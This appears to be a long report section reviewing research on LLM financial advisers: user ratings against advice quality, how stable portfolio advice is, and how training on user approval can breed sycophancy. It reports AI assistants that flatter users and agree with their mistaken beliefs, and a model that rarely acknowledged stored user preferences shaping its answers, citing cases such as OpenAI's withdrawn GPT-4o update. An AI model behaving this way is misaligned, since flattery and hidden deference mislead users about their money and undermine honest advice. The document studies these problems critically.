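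Estimates of how many people ask AI about money depend on the question. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, cite surveys in which around half of adults in the United States and Britain said they used such tools for financial guidance. In their own survey of about 1,000 Americans, 48% had done so in the past three months, most often about saving or investing. These people had signed up to an online research platform, so they were probably more at ease with technology than most. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, cite a nationally representative survey of Americans in which 18% of those who had looked for financial guidance in the past year used an AI tool and 32% consulted a professional. People had considerably less confidence in the AI tools than in the professionals.

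### A cheerful chatbot and a cautious one

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, measured what users thought of an LLM adviser and how well it helped them. They recruited 64 people at a university and kept 60 after excluding invalid data. All the chatbots ran on Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and the conversations took place in late 2024.

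Each participant played an assigned investor. One of the three, for example, wanted stable returns and regular dividends from well-established companies. Participants read a short story about their investor instead of a list of preferences, so the chatbot had to ask questions to work out the investor's three main preferences. The participant then discussed four stocks with the chatbot, one at a time, and ranked them by how much they wanted to invest in each. A financial expert had already scored each stock from 0 to 3, with one point for each preference it met. A closer match between the participant's ranking and the expert's indicated better advice.

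The researchers measured closeness with Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average when one of them is random. For four stocks without ties,

ρ = 1 − (d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄²) / 10,

where each d is the number of places between a stock's position in one ranking and its position in the other. A participant who swaps the expert's top two stocks but gets the rest right has two differences of 1, and scores 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. One who gets the whole order backwards has differences of 3, 1, 1 and 3, and scores −1.

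About half of the participants compared two chatbot personalities, using both in random order. The researchers instructed one chatbot to be extroverted, agreeable and relaxed, and the other to be conscientious, reserved and anxious. Participants scored 0.122 on average with the extroverted chatbot and 0.26 with the conscientious one. Both scores are poor, since they are much closer to a random ranking's score than to the expert's.

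The table shows how participants rated the two on a scale from 1 to 7. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if users actually felt the same about both:

| | Conscientious | Extroverted | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to use it for such decisions | 4.89 | 5.46 | 0.005 |
| Overall satisfaction | 5.27 | 5.58 | 0.179 |
| Content to rely on it (emotional trust) | 5.04 | 5.15 | 0.600 |
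| Gave good suggestions | 5.42 | 5.54 | 0.425 |
| Knew the stock well | 5.96 | 6.08 | 0.538 |
| Understood my needs | 5.50 | 5.50 | 0.663 |
| Provided the knowledge needed | 5.69 | 5.65 | 0.953 |

Participants were more willing to use the extroverted chatbot. This result is unlikely to be due to luck, even though participants were asked seven questions, because the probability of getting a p-value this low on at least one of them by chance alone is at most 3.5%. However, willingness to use an adviser is closer to staying with one than to being satisfied with one, and none of the other six differences was statistically significant.

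The difference in satisfaction between the two chatbots could easily be due to chance, although the study's abstract says that users reported being more satisfied with the extroverted chatbot and having more emotional trust in it, despite its worse advice. The difference in emotional trust was significant only among participants for whom both chatbots had captured at least half of the investor's preferences (5.24 against 4.71, p = 0.034). That group seems to have been tiny. The published averages fit 17 people, and those in the table fit 26 people instead of the 31 the researchers report.

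*High-Stakes Personalization* (2026) cites what appears to be the same experiment as a sign that satisfaction and quality can be inversely correlated. The experiment's satisfaction ratings are too weak to support this stronger claim.

### Whether the cheerful chatbot gave worse advice

Takayanagi and colleagues report no test of whether the difference in quality between the two personalities was itself significant, but a rough check is possible. If people ranked four stocks at random, their scores would have a standard deviation of 1/√3, or about 0.58. Real scores that average close to zero probably vary by about as much. With some 30 scores for each chatbot, the standard error of the difference is therefore about

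√(1/3 × (1/30 + 1/30)) ≈ 0.15.

The observed difference was 0.14, which is less than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. A study would need roughly 270 users per chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

In the conversations, the extroverted chatbot used more positive words, while the conscientious one used more negative words and more words expressing uncertainty. These differences were statistically significant. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the extroverted chatbot concentrated on a stock's attractions and overlooked serious drawbacks. Seven participants described it as clear, assertive and cheerful, and found the conscientious one analytical but less confident. It is plausible that people preferred the extroverted chatbot for the same optimism that made its advice worse, but the rankings are not enough to establish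 this.

The remaining participants compared a chatbot that used the investor's preferences with one that ignored them. They scored 0.31 with the personalised chatbot and 0.11 with the other. When the personalised chatbot had captured most of the preferences correctly, they scored 0.48, significantly higher than 0.11. When it had not, they scored −0.23, which is worse than ranking the stocks at random.

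These failures were common. Across all versions, the chatbots captured 70% of the preferences on average, compared with 85% for a human expert. Some participants confused growth stocks with value stocks, and sometimes the chatbot invented a preference or ignored one the participant had stated. For the risk-taking investor, the chatbots captured 53%, about the same as guessing. The successful conversations therefore mostly involved the two easier investors, which may partly explain why those conversations scored higher.

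Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that participants could not consistently tell a good adviser from a bad one. Participants rated the personalised and impersonal chatbots similarly, and only the rating for providing the necessary knowledge differed significantly, at 5.97 against 5.52. However, when the personalised chatbot had captured their preferences, participants rated it higher on all seven questions, and satisfaction was 5.81 against 5.43 (p = 0.098). This comparison included only about 21 people, too few to show whether users notice a difference in quality slightly or not at all.

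The participants also had no money at stake and were judging whether the stocks suited somebody else. People investing their own savings might have asked harder questions, or been reassured even more easily. The test of quality covered only how well four individual stocks matched three preferences. It ignored fees and diversification, and a good adviser might have told most of these investors to buy a fund instead.

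### The same advice in different words

When Takayanagi and colleagues changed the chatbot's manner, the content of its advice changed too. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) kept the content fixed in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*. This appears to be the experiment they also describe in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, so this report counts its 285 American participants only once.

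The researchers wrote three versions of advice for each of eight personal finance decisions. The three versions had the same facts, figures, reasoning and recommendation. One had the neutral, analytical style of an AI assistant, one the structured style of a financial planner, and one the informal style of an online forum, with personal experience added. Some participants saw the correct source above each piece of advice, some saw no source, and some saw a false one. Each participant rated four pieces of advice on ten questions.

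Participants rated the planner style above the AI style on nine of the ten measures. They found it easier to read, better suited to the person in the story, less likely to mislead and more trustworthy. The differences ranged from 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations. The difference for overall quality was 0.27. If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen rating of the planner version would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the AI version about 58% of the time. This modest advantage can't come from better financial content, because both versions made the same recommendation.

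The style of the advice mattered more than its source label. Participants preferred the planner style even when they saw no label, and correct labels made little difference. Falsely labeling AI-style advice as coming from a planner or a forum raised its ratings for overall quality and for suiting the person's situation by 0.42 standard deviations.

An AI system produced the first version of each piece of advice, and the researchers wrote the other two by hand, so the planner style may simply have been better written. The result therefore doesn't show that people prefer real planners to real chatbots. A firm could also instruct a model to write in the planner style.

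Kapadia and colleagues also found that style, label and type of decision explained at most 15% of the variation in how people rated the quality of the advice, how much they would trust it and how comfortable they would be following it. When they added the same people's opinions of its clarity, safety and source, they could explain 83% of the variation in comfort with following it. Participants who liked one aspect of the advice evidently tended to like the others. Each person answered all the questions about a piece of advice together, so a single overall impression could produce most of this pattern. A firm that asks users about clarity, trust and quality separately may learn little more than it would from one question.

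### How much of the advice people follow

People can approve of advice and then ignore it. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied what 400 employed South Koreans aged 35 to 55 did with recommendations from an AI system. All had workplace pensions that let them choose their own investments. Each divided an imaginary pension among 11 products, saw the AI's recommendation, and could then revise their choice. They could earn a bonus of up to 30,000 won, depending on how their final portfolio did in a simulation.

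The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two recommendations, both based on the same information about the products. GPT-4 Turbo had produced an aggressive portfolio with 60% in products classed as high or very high risk. GPT-4o had produced a conservative one with 20% in them. To measure the influence of the advice, the researchers gave every portfolio a position between the two:

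position = Σ (Aᵢ − Cᵢ)(pᵢ − Cᵢ) / Σ (Aᵢ − Cᵢ)²,

where Aᵢ, Cᵢ and pᵢ are the percentages in product i in the aggressive recommendation, the conservative recommendation and the participant's portfolio. The conservative recommendation is at 0, the aggressive one at 1, and an even mixture of the two at 0.5.

After adjusting for participants' first choices, about 37% of the difference between the aggressive and conservative recommendations carried over into their portfolios, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. This changed their expected return by about one percentage point a year and their volatility by about two. A short explanation of the recommendation made no detectable difference.

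Of all participants, 81% changed their portfolio, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation they had seen, on average by about half of the suggested amount. By contrast, only 5% of the German brokerage's customers used the free advice they were offered. Much of the difference is probably because the Korean participants were shown the advice without having to ask for it or open it.

Neither recommendation was clearly better. The aggressive one had a lower Sharpe ratio, but this ranking reverses if the products' returns are slightly positively correlated. The experiment therefore shows that people will take noticeably more or less risk depending on which reasonable-looking portfolio they see, but not whether they would resist a bad one.

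Choi and colleagues found that 27% of participants believed their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommended one, but this was true for only 3%. This suggests that many people would find it hard to judge the advice. The overconfident participants changed their portfolios as much as everyone else did, but less of the change was in the recommended direction. Participants gave these opinions after making their decision, so some may have been justifying what they had done.

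### One answer that decides the portfolio

The recommendations in the Korean experiment also varied by chance. Choi and colleagues asked each model the same question 100 times and used its most common answer, which GPT-4o gave only 16 times. Newer models answer an identical question more consistently, but changing one detail can change their answers greatly.

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) created 1,000 imaginary clients who varied in age, income, savings, time horizon and risk tolerance. They asked GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 (Nano, Mini and the full model) to build each client a portfolio from 20 products. They then fitted a simpler statistical model to the recommendations to find which client traits predicted them.

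In most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for between 57% and 88% of the predictive weight, and income for very little. Ross and Lo call this heuristic collapse, meaning that a decision that should depend on many things depends on only one or two. They measure it by adding up the squares of each trait's share of the weight. The result is 1 if a single trait has all the weight, and close to 0 if many traits matter equally. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for the percentage in shares, while the full GPT-5.4 spread its weight more evenly.

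Letting the models search the web reduced their reliance on a single trait for some types of investment but not others, and it made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more alike across clients.

Ross and Lo argue that suitability rules require an adviser to consider the client's whole situation, so a recommendation that follows mainly from one answer can't be suitable. They do not claim to know the right portfolio for any client. An economist might reply that risk tolerance should matter a great deal, since in the model of trusted advisers described earlier, the client's anxiety about risk is one of only a few things that determine how much she should hold in shares. Human advisers in Canada seem to have the opposite fault, since their clients' portfolios depended more on the adviser than on anything the clients said. An LLM adviser that responds to the client might be an improvement, if her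 answer is reliable.

People's stated willingness to take financial risk often changes. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used an American survey that put the question to the same households in 2007 and 2009, with four possible answers ranging from taking substantial risks to taking none. Even when the same member of the household replied both times, 41% gave a different answer.

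The researchers selected 800 of these households and asked seven current models what percentage of each household's savings should be in shares. They asked once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, and left everything else unchanged. To see how much the advice varied by chance, they also asked some questions twice in identical form. The table shows the average change in the recommended percentage, in points:

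| | All households | Households whose answer changed | Identical question asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

If shares earn 5 percentage points a year more than cash and have a volatility of 15%, moving 30% of a client's savings from cash into shares raises her expected return by 1.5 points a year and her volatility by up to 4.5 points. She would not know that a different answer on another day would have changed her portfolio this much. The advice would probably feel personal, because it agrees with what she has just said about herself.

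Some of the households may really have changed their minds, especially as the financial crisis came between the two surveys. But Bakshi and colleagues found changes of 11 to 18 points among 171 other people who answered a similar question twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between.

### How much a changed answer should count

Advice should respond to a changed answer to some extent, and Bakshi and colleagues use the statistical theory of measurement error to estimate how much. The two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.47. If nobody's real attitude changed, that means 47% of the variation in the answers reflects lasting differences between people, and the rest is noise. The household's age, wealth and other facts already predict 21% of the variation. An adviser who knows those facts should therefore treat only

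(0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.33

of a change in the answer as a real change in attitude. By this standard the models responded 2.4 to 3.3 times too strongly. The estimate assumes that a model told that the answers are very reliable will respond as it would to the client's true attitude, which nobody can check. The excess also shrinks if the answers are more reliable than they seem. With a reliability of 0.8, which is higher than the researchers have seen for any single question of this kind, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be about right and the others would still respond 1.3 to 1.5 times too strongly.

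The advice was least stable for young clients. The recommended percentage in shares moved by an average of 20 points for people under 40 and 10 points for those aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models' recommendations also shifted more when they did.

Bakshi and colleagues warned the models that people often answer this question differently the second time. The advice became steadier in most cases, but it matched cautious clients' answers less closely. For people who had said they were unwilling to take any risk, the models now recommended putting 22% of their money in shares, up from 4%. That would help a client who had ticked the wrong box, but it goes against the wishes of anyone who had answered accurately.

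A single follow-up question worked much better. In a scripted test with 200 of the households, the client gave a new answer one step away from her old one, and the chatbot asked about the difference. When she replied that she had picked the wrong statement, the recommendation moved by only 1.9 points, compared with 33.5 points without the question. When she confirmed that her attitude had changed, the recommendation moved slightly more than without the question. Real clients give less clear replies, and a chatbot might not ask the question on its own, since the researchers supplied it in this test. Participants in Takayanagi and colleagues' study also gave contradictory answers that the chatbot failed to resolve.

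The audit doesn't show that LLM advisers are worse than human ones. A human adviser who relied on a single answer would have the same problem. However, Bakshi and colleagues cite research that found an LLM's advice was about three times as sensitive to stated risk tolerance as human advice.

### What the advice would do over a lifetime

Consistent advice can still be bad, so Choukhmane and colleagues examined what would happen to people who followed an LLM's advice. They asked their survey respondents to write to an LLM in their own words, describing their finances and then asking for advice on spending and investing. They used these messages to simulate 1,000 lives from the age of 22. In each simulated year, they took a message from a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, replaced the personal details with the simulated person's, and sent it to GPT-5.2. The simulated person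 followed the advice and then faced random changes in income, employment and investment returns before the next year began.

The advice was broadly sound and close to what economists recommend for saving over a lifetime. Nearly everyone who followed it had savings of more than $10,000 by age 30, which many real respondents did not have at any age. Nearly everyone also invested in shares, mostly through diversified funds. The recommended percentage in shares averaged about 65% and began to fall at about age 45. Results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

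The human advisers in the Boston audit rarely encouraged index funds, so the LLM probably gave better advice than they did on investment costs. It also raised matters that people had not mentioned, which suggests it was not simply agreeing with them. Ready cash for emergencies came up in 84% of its replies but in only 6% of respondents' messages.

Lower fees also mean that a client who would otherwise hold cash can break even with less of her money in shares. At the Canadian fees used earlier, she needed half. If a free chatbot sends her to an index fund that charges 0.2%, she needs 0.2 / 5, or 4%. But this assumes that she follows the advice and keeps her shares when the market falls, and a nervous client might do that only with the help of a person she trusts.

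The details of the advice were weaker. GPT-5.2 relied on rules of thumb and round numbers. It told people who lost a job to cut their spending sharply, even if they had enough savings to avoid it, and it told retirees to spend too little. It also let portfolios drift as markets moved instead of restoring the intended mix. When the researchers wrote a longer, structured message with full details of the person's finances, the advice on spending improved, but the portfolios still drifted. Real users give much less information. Their descriptions of their finances averaged 43 words, and only 34% included a dollar amount.

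The quality of the advice therefore depends partly on the client. Simulated people were about 5% wealthier at 60 when their messages came from respondents with high rather than low financial literacy. There was a similar difference between messages from people who had and had not used AI for financial guidance before, and between messages from men and women. The AI recommended that men hold more in shares. To find out why, the researchers took messages that did not reveal the writer's sex and added a phrase such as "I am a man". The label alone accounted for about a third of the gap in recommended share funds, and what men and women had written accounted for the rest.

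An AI adviser that gives good general advice can still make errors when a user's beliefs are mistaken. *The Price of Agreement* (2026) reports that LLMs carrying out financial tasks became much less accurate when information about the user contradicted the correct answer. The experiments with actors showed that early agreement can win a client's trust, so users may like errors of this kind.

### Attempts to score approval and quality separately

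Several newer tests are designed to separate what people want from what is good for them. In *Conv-FinRe*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) had ten people choose repeatedly among ten American stocks over a simulated 30 days. They then asked various LLMs to rank the stocks for each person, and compared the rankings with the person's own choices and with a formula for what would have suited that person. Models whose rankings fit the formula well often failed to match people's choices, and the rankings that did match them tended to reflect short-lived whims.

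The formula is a doubtful standard of quality, though. It scores each stock by its average return over the previous seven days, minus penalties for volatility and for its largest fall. A week's return does little to predict a stock's future returns. The researchers also inferred each person's penalties from the same choices that the formula is supposed to improve on. The test shows that imitating users and advising them well are different goals, but it doesn't show which models give good advice.

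In *ShiJianBench*, Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how LLM advice affects investors' results. They used LLMs to simulate investors, adjusting them until they bought and sold roughly as 7,199 real users had. Each simulated investor went through the same five years of the Chinese fund market with and without a given LLM adviser, so any systematic difference should have come from the advice. Another LLM graded the adviser's replies. Accurate and personalised replies did not lead to proportionally better results for the investor.

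Part of that gap may be luck, because a good recommendation can do badly in the one period of market history the test uses. The simulated investors may also react to advice differently from real ones. Neither test measured what real users thought of the advice. The experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues did, and despite its faults it may be the only published study that compares real users' ratings of an LLM financial adviser with an independent measure of how well it served them.

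## What happens when user approval is the target for an AI financial assistant

A client's high rating of a human adviser may affect the adviser's bonus, but it does little to change what the next client hears. A company can train an AI assistant on such ratings, and every user then gets the result. User approval here means ratings, thumbs-up clicks, preferences between answers or continued use, taken as a measure of an assistant's quality. If users can't reliably tell good financial advice from bad, training an assistant to win their approval may make it more pleasing without improving its advice.

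### How approval enters an assistant

In the usual training method, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. The company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

If A scores one point higher than B, this probability is about 73%. The company then adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

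The people who make these comparisons are often trained annotators with written guidelines, who can mark down flattery if the guidelines tell them to. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta also used feedback from ordinary users. People using Meta's chatbot can mark an answer with a heart, but do so for only about 0.1% of messages. The researchers chose hearts partly because giving them was correlated with retention. When a new user's rate of giving hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher.

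The researchers trained three versions of an assistant that differed only in the weight given to hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further with the heavier weight. The assistant's tone became more positive and bubbly. Training too hard for hearts could also produce repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which attracted hearts but didn't help users.

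The reward model also tended to give lower scores to justified refusals, because users seldom reward an assistant for saying no. Meta's test was not about money, but much good financial advice resembles a refusal, such as telling a user that she can't afford to retire yet or shouldn't buy the share she is excited about.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on improving a chatbot in everyday use, reports a related problem with thumbs-up clicks. Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but reacted to the final answer, so a model trained on the clicks tended to give long answers instead of asking questions. A financial assistant trained the same way might learn not to ask the kind of clarifying question that steadied the advice in the audit by Bakshi and colleagues. The chatbot's developers decided not to train directly on the clicks, but still used them to help rank candidate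 answers.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to agree with or flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

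A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how this happened. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the account includes no test that removed only the clicks, so we can't tell how much of the problem they caused.

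Before the release, OpenAI had run an A/B test, comparing the clicks, preferences and usage of a small group of users who tried the new version with those of other users. The small group seemed to like the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision. It has since committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

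As in the Australian shadow shopping, users approved of something that experts doubted, though the testers had only an impression, while the Australian analysts had benchmarks. A short trial had missed the problem, but it became obvious within days of wider use, helped by user feedback that OpenAI monitored over the weekend after the release. Because an overpriced fund doesn't feel strange to its owner, financial harm would probably take much longer to notice.

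### Experiments on agreeable assistants

Most experiments on this question concern quarrels and opinions, so their results may not carry over fully to finance. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or did not. People rated the agreeable chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They were also surer that they had been right and less willing to make amends. An investor who discusses a risky plan with such a chatbot might also become surer of the plan.

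A newer study suggests that making an assistant more agreeable raises user approval only up to a point. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared a standard version of GPT-5.4-mini with versions instructed to be objective, mildly agreeable or strongly agreeable. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up correct 82% of the time, the standard version 60% and the strongly agreeable version 9%. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions. They rated their satisfaction with the objective version at 3.76 out of 5 and with the standard version at 4.41. The strongly agreeable version's score did not differ significantly from the standard version's.

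A company that looked only at satisfaction would therefore have had little reason to prefer a model that was right 60% of the time under pressure over one that was right 9% of the time. But the ratings and the accuracy came from different tasks, and nobody knowingly chose a wrong answer. The instructions changed the chatbot's warmth as well as its willingness to agree, so a more tactful objective version might have closed some of the gap.

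*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports that ratings of answers about personal and work conflicts improved as the answers went from critical to neutral or supportive, then fell when the answers became strongly flattering. If the pattern holds for finance, training on approval is more likely to produce a mildly agreeable assistant than a fawning one, and users would find mild agreeableness harder to notice.

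Biased feedback can also make a model less honest in general. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) describes an experiment in which a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained on feedback from its conversations. The model's honesty score fell substantially when the share of biased feedback reached nearly 40%. Larger models may be less susceptible.

The best evidence from finance concerns how models answer rather than how companies train them. For *The Price of Agreement*, researchers at Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, tested eight models on questions about companies' financial reports. They then added invented user preferences and beliefs that contradicted the right answer. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 83% to 24%. Telling GPT-5.2 that its answer was wrong did not lower its accuracy. On a second set of tasks, the researchers put the preferences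 in a memory that the model could look up, and GPT-5.2 acknowledged their influence in only 2% of cases. The added information was deliberately misleading and the tasks did not involve personal advice, but an assistant that remembers its users will store some of their mistaken beliefs too.

Choukhmane and colleagues raise the concern that LLMs built for engagement would tell people what they want to hear, but they found GPT-5.2's advice on saving and investing mostly sound. However, their respondents were asking for advice, and most were probably not seeking approval for a decision. A user strongly attached to one company's shares would be a harder test.

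### What choosing by approval does to quality

An invented example shows how a weak link between approval and quality can become a problem. Suppose that an assistant writes 16 answers to a question, and the company keeps the one with the highest user rating. Let A be an answer's agreeableness and Q its quality, both in standard deviations from the average, with

rating = 0.9 × A + 0.1 × Q.

If the scores follow bell curves, the highest of 16 ratings is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The expected change in quality is that figure times the correlation between quality and the rating:

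1.77 × (0.1 + 0.9ρ) / √(0.82 + 0.18ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between agreeableness and quality. The table gives the results in standard deviations:

| ρ | Change in quality | Change in agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | +0.7 | +1.8 |
| 0 | +0.2 | +1.8 |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +1.8 |

Choosing on quality alone would have raised quality by 1.8 in every row. Choosing by rating improves the advice somewhat if the two are unrelated, but makes it worse if ρ is below about −0.11. Ratings rise by 1.77 of their own standard deviations in all three cases, so the company can't use them to tell which case it is in. Choosing more strictly makes the worst case worse. With 1,000 answers instead of 16, quality would fall by about 0.6.

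The weights are made up, but whether ρ is positive or negative in practice is an open question. Han and colleagues at Meta found that heart reactions correlated positively with helpfulness but negatively with safety. In finance, ρ is probably positive when users want a pension rule explained, since a clear and friendly explanation is both pleasant and useful, but negative when they want approval for a bad idea. A positive average over all conversations could hide this second group, which includes many of the people who most need advice.

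### What replaces the commission

LLM advisers' freedom from commission may not last, as companies have to pay for their assistants somehow.

In May 2026, OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that American ChatGPT Pro subscribers could link their financial accounts to the chatbot. Subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan got access in June. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI, Plaid team up for personalised financial advice*, ChatGPT could read the accounts but not move money, and OpenAI said that it did not replace professional advice. Chen's *Claude Personal Finance vs. ChatGPT Finances* (2026) reports that by November a competing service, Claude Personal Finance, could also read users' bank accounts, but with different privacy settings. Brokers such as Charles Schwab were adding AI to their advice services. A broker's assistant might favour the broker's own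 products, as advisers at Australian banks favoured their employers' products.

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT to people on its Free and Go plans in February 2026. Sheena saw ads from the broker Robinhood and from BestMoney, which compares financial products (*OpenAI is allowing financial services brands into the ChatGPT ads pilot*). In April, OpenAI ended its default ban on ads in all financial conversations, according to Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*. A spokesperson said these ads would be limited, giving the example of an ad for a budgeting tool next to a broad question about money. By August, OpenAI had changed its advertising rules four times since March, according to Southern (2026) in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*.

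OpenAI says that ChatGPT's ads appear beside a conversation and do not change the answers, according to The Straits Times' *New world for users and brands as ads hit AI chatbots*. If so, they are less harmful than a commission, which gives the adviser a reason to recommend the product himself. But OpenAI lets advertisers bid for clicks, and a user who hears that she should leave her index fund alone has little reason to click on anything. That advice would probably earn OpenAI little, as it would a broker on commission. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether this affected training. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026), in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, examine who sees the ads, not whether the answers change.

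The Next Web asks whether people should connect a bank account to a chatbot that also shows them ads. When OpenAI extended account linking in June, only Plus and Pro subscribers could link accounts, and only Free and Go users saw ads. OpenAI still had an incentive to please Plus and Pro subscribers, because they could cancel if they disliked what the chatbot told them.

Other arrangements would come closer to a commission. iAfrica reports that OpenAI planned to connect ChatGPT to Intuit, a financial software company, partly so that users could learn how likely they were to get a particular credit card. That would save some people a failed application. But if the card issuer paid OpenAI for each customer, OpenAI would gain from recommending a card to someone who should be paying off the ones she has. iAfrica mentions no such payment. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*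 introduced a test of Sponsored Agents, chatbots that users can talk to after clicking on a company's ad. Users who trust ChatGPT might also trust the sponsor's chatbot without thinking much about the change.

Sellers can also influence an assistant without paying its owner. The Straits Times describes firms that help brands appear in chatbots' ordinary answers, for example by adding references to scientific papers on the brands' websites. A fund company could use such methods to promote an expensive fund, which would make the assistant's advice worse even though the assistant had no conflict of interest.

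A warning may not help users much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that, in conversations about personal conflicts, labels changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them. Disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest also did not protect people in the experiments with coins in a jar.

The American duties described earlier apply to brokers and registered advisers. They should protect a broker's client when the broker uses an LLM, but it is less clear how far they apply to a general-purpose chatbot whose owner says it is no substitute for a professional. The restrictions on ads in financial conversations described above are OpenAI's own policy, which it can change at any time.

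### Measuring the advice instead

AI assistants are at least much easier to test than human advisers. A researcher can ask a chatbot thousands of questions in a day, while shadow shopping advisers takes months.

Experts could grade a random sample of real conversations, with users' permission. If 5% of the advice were poor, a sample of 400 would usually give an estimate between 3% and 7%, while a sample of 64 could give one anywhere from zero to about 10%. Experts are expensive and disagree about portfolios, so companies will be tempted to use LLMs as graders. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, found that LLM judges frequently failed to recognise the answer that had fixed a problem. A company that knows the marking scheme could train its assistant to mention debts, insurance and emergency savings in every reply, whether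 or not they matter. OpenAI has worked with finance experts on a benchmark to improve its models' personal finance answers, according to iAfrica. That seems sensible, but outside graders would need questions the company had not trained on.

The cost of a recommendation is easier to agree on. A grader can add up the fund charges, trading costs and subscription, then compare the total with the cost of a cheap benchmark portfolio. A $20 monthly subscription that the user wants only for investment advice costs 1% a year of a $24,000 portfolio, but 4.8% of a $5,000 one. A low total doesn't make the advice suitable, since even the cheapest index fund is a poor choice for someone with large credit card debts. The assistant's owner could also earn money in ways that this total leaves out. A savings account at a partner bank may have no fees but pay one percentage point less interest than its competitors,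 so the grader should count lost interest as a cost.

Test clients could catch some of this by asking questions with known right answers, such as whether to pay off a credit card or which of several near-identical index funds to buy, as in the experiment with actors. Each client could ask twice, the second time adding a mistaken belief, such as that expensive funds have better managers. The fall in accuracy would show how much worse the advice gets when the assistant tries to agree with the client. But few financial questions have one right answer. Choukhmane and colleagues offer broader checks, such as whether the advice keeps a person's spending steady after she loses a job, but these depend on accepting a particular economic theory. Testers would also have to keep their questions secret and replace them often, because companies can train on public questions, deliberately or not.

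Another test is to change a detail that should not matter and check that the advice stays the same. Choukhmane and colleagues did this with labels for sex, as described earlier, and for race. The race labels made essentially no difference. An assistant could get a perfect score by recommending the same expensive fund to everyone, so testers should also change details that ought to matter, such as a large debt, and check that the advice changes. Someone still has to decide which details are irrelevant. A person's sex, for example, may matter for an annuity because women tend to live longer.

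The most direct measure is to find out later what happened to the people who got the advice. With permission, a company could use their linked accounts to see whether they had paid off debts, built up savings or moved to cheaper funds, without relying on their memories. Returns would still be a poor measure, even with a huge number of users, because an assistant may recommend the same funds to all of them. Suppose that each user's yearly difference from the benchmark has a standard deviation of 5 points, and that the differences have a correlation of 0.1 between users. The standard error of the average can't fall below

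5 × √0.1 ≈ 1.6 points

in any one year, even with a million users.

Follow-up is also slow, and the company may have replaced the model by the time the results arrive. Users who took the advice may differ from those who ignored it, so the company should randomly assign people to different versions of the assistant. It should then compare everyone assigned, including those who stopped using it, because counting only the people who stayed could make the results look better than they were. Unless the company had to name its outcomes in advance, it could also measure twenty and publish only the three that improved.

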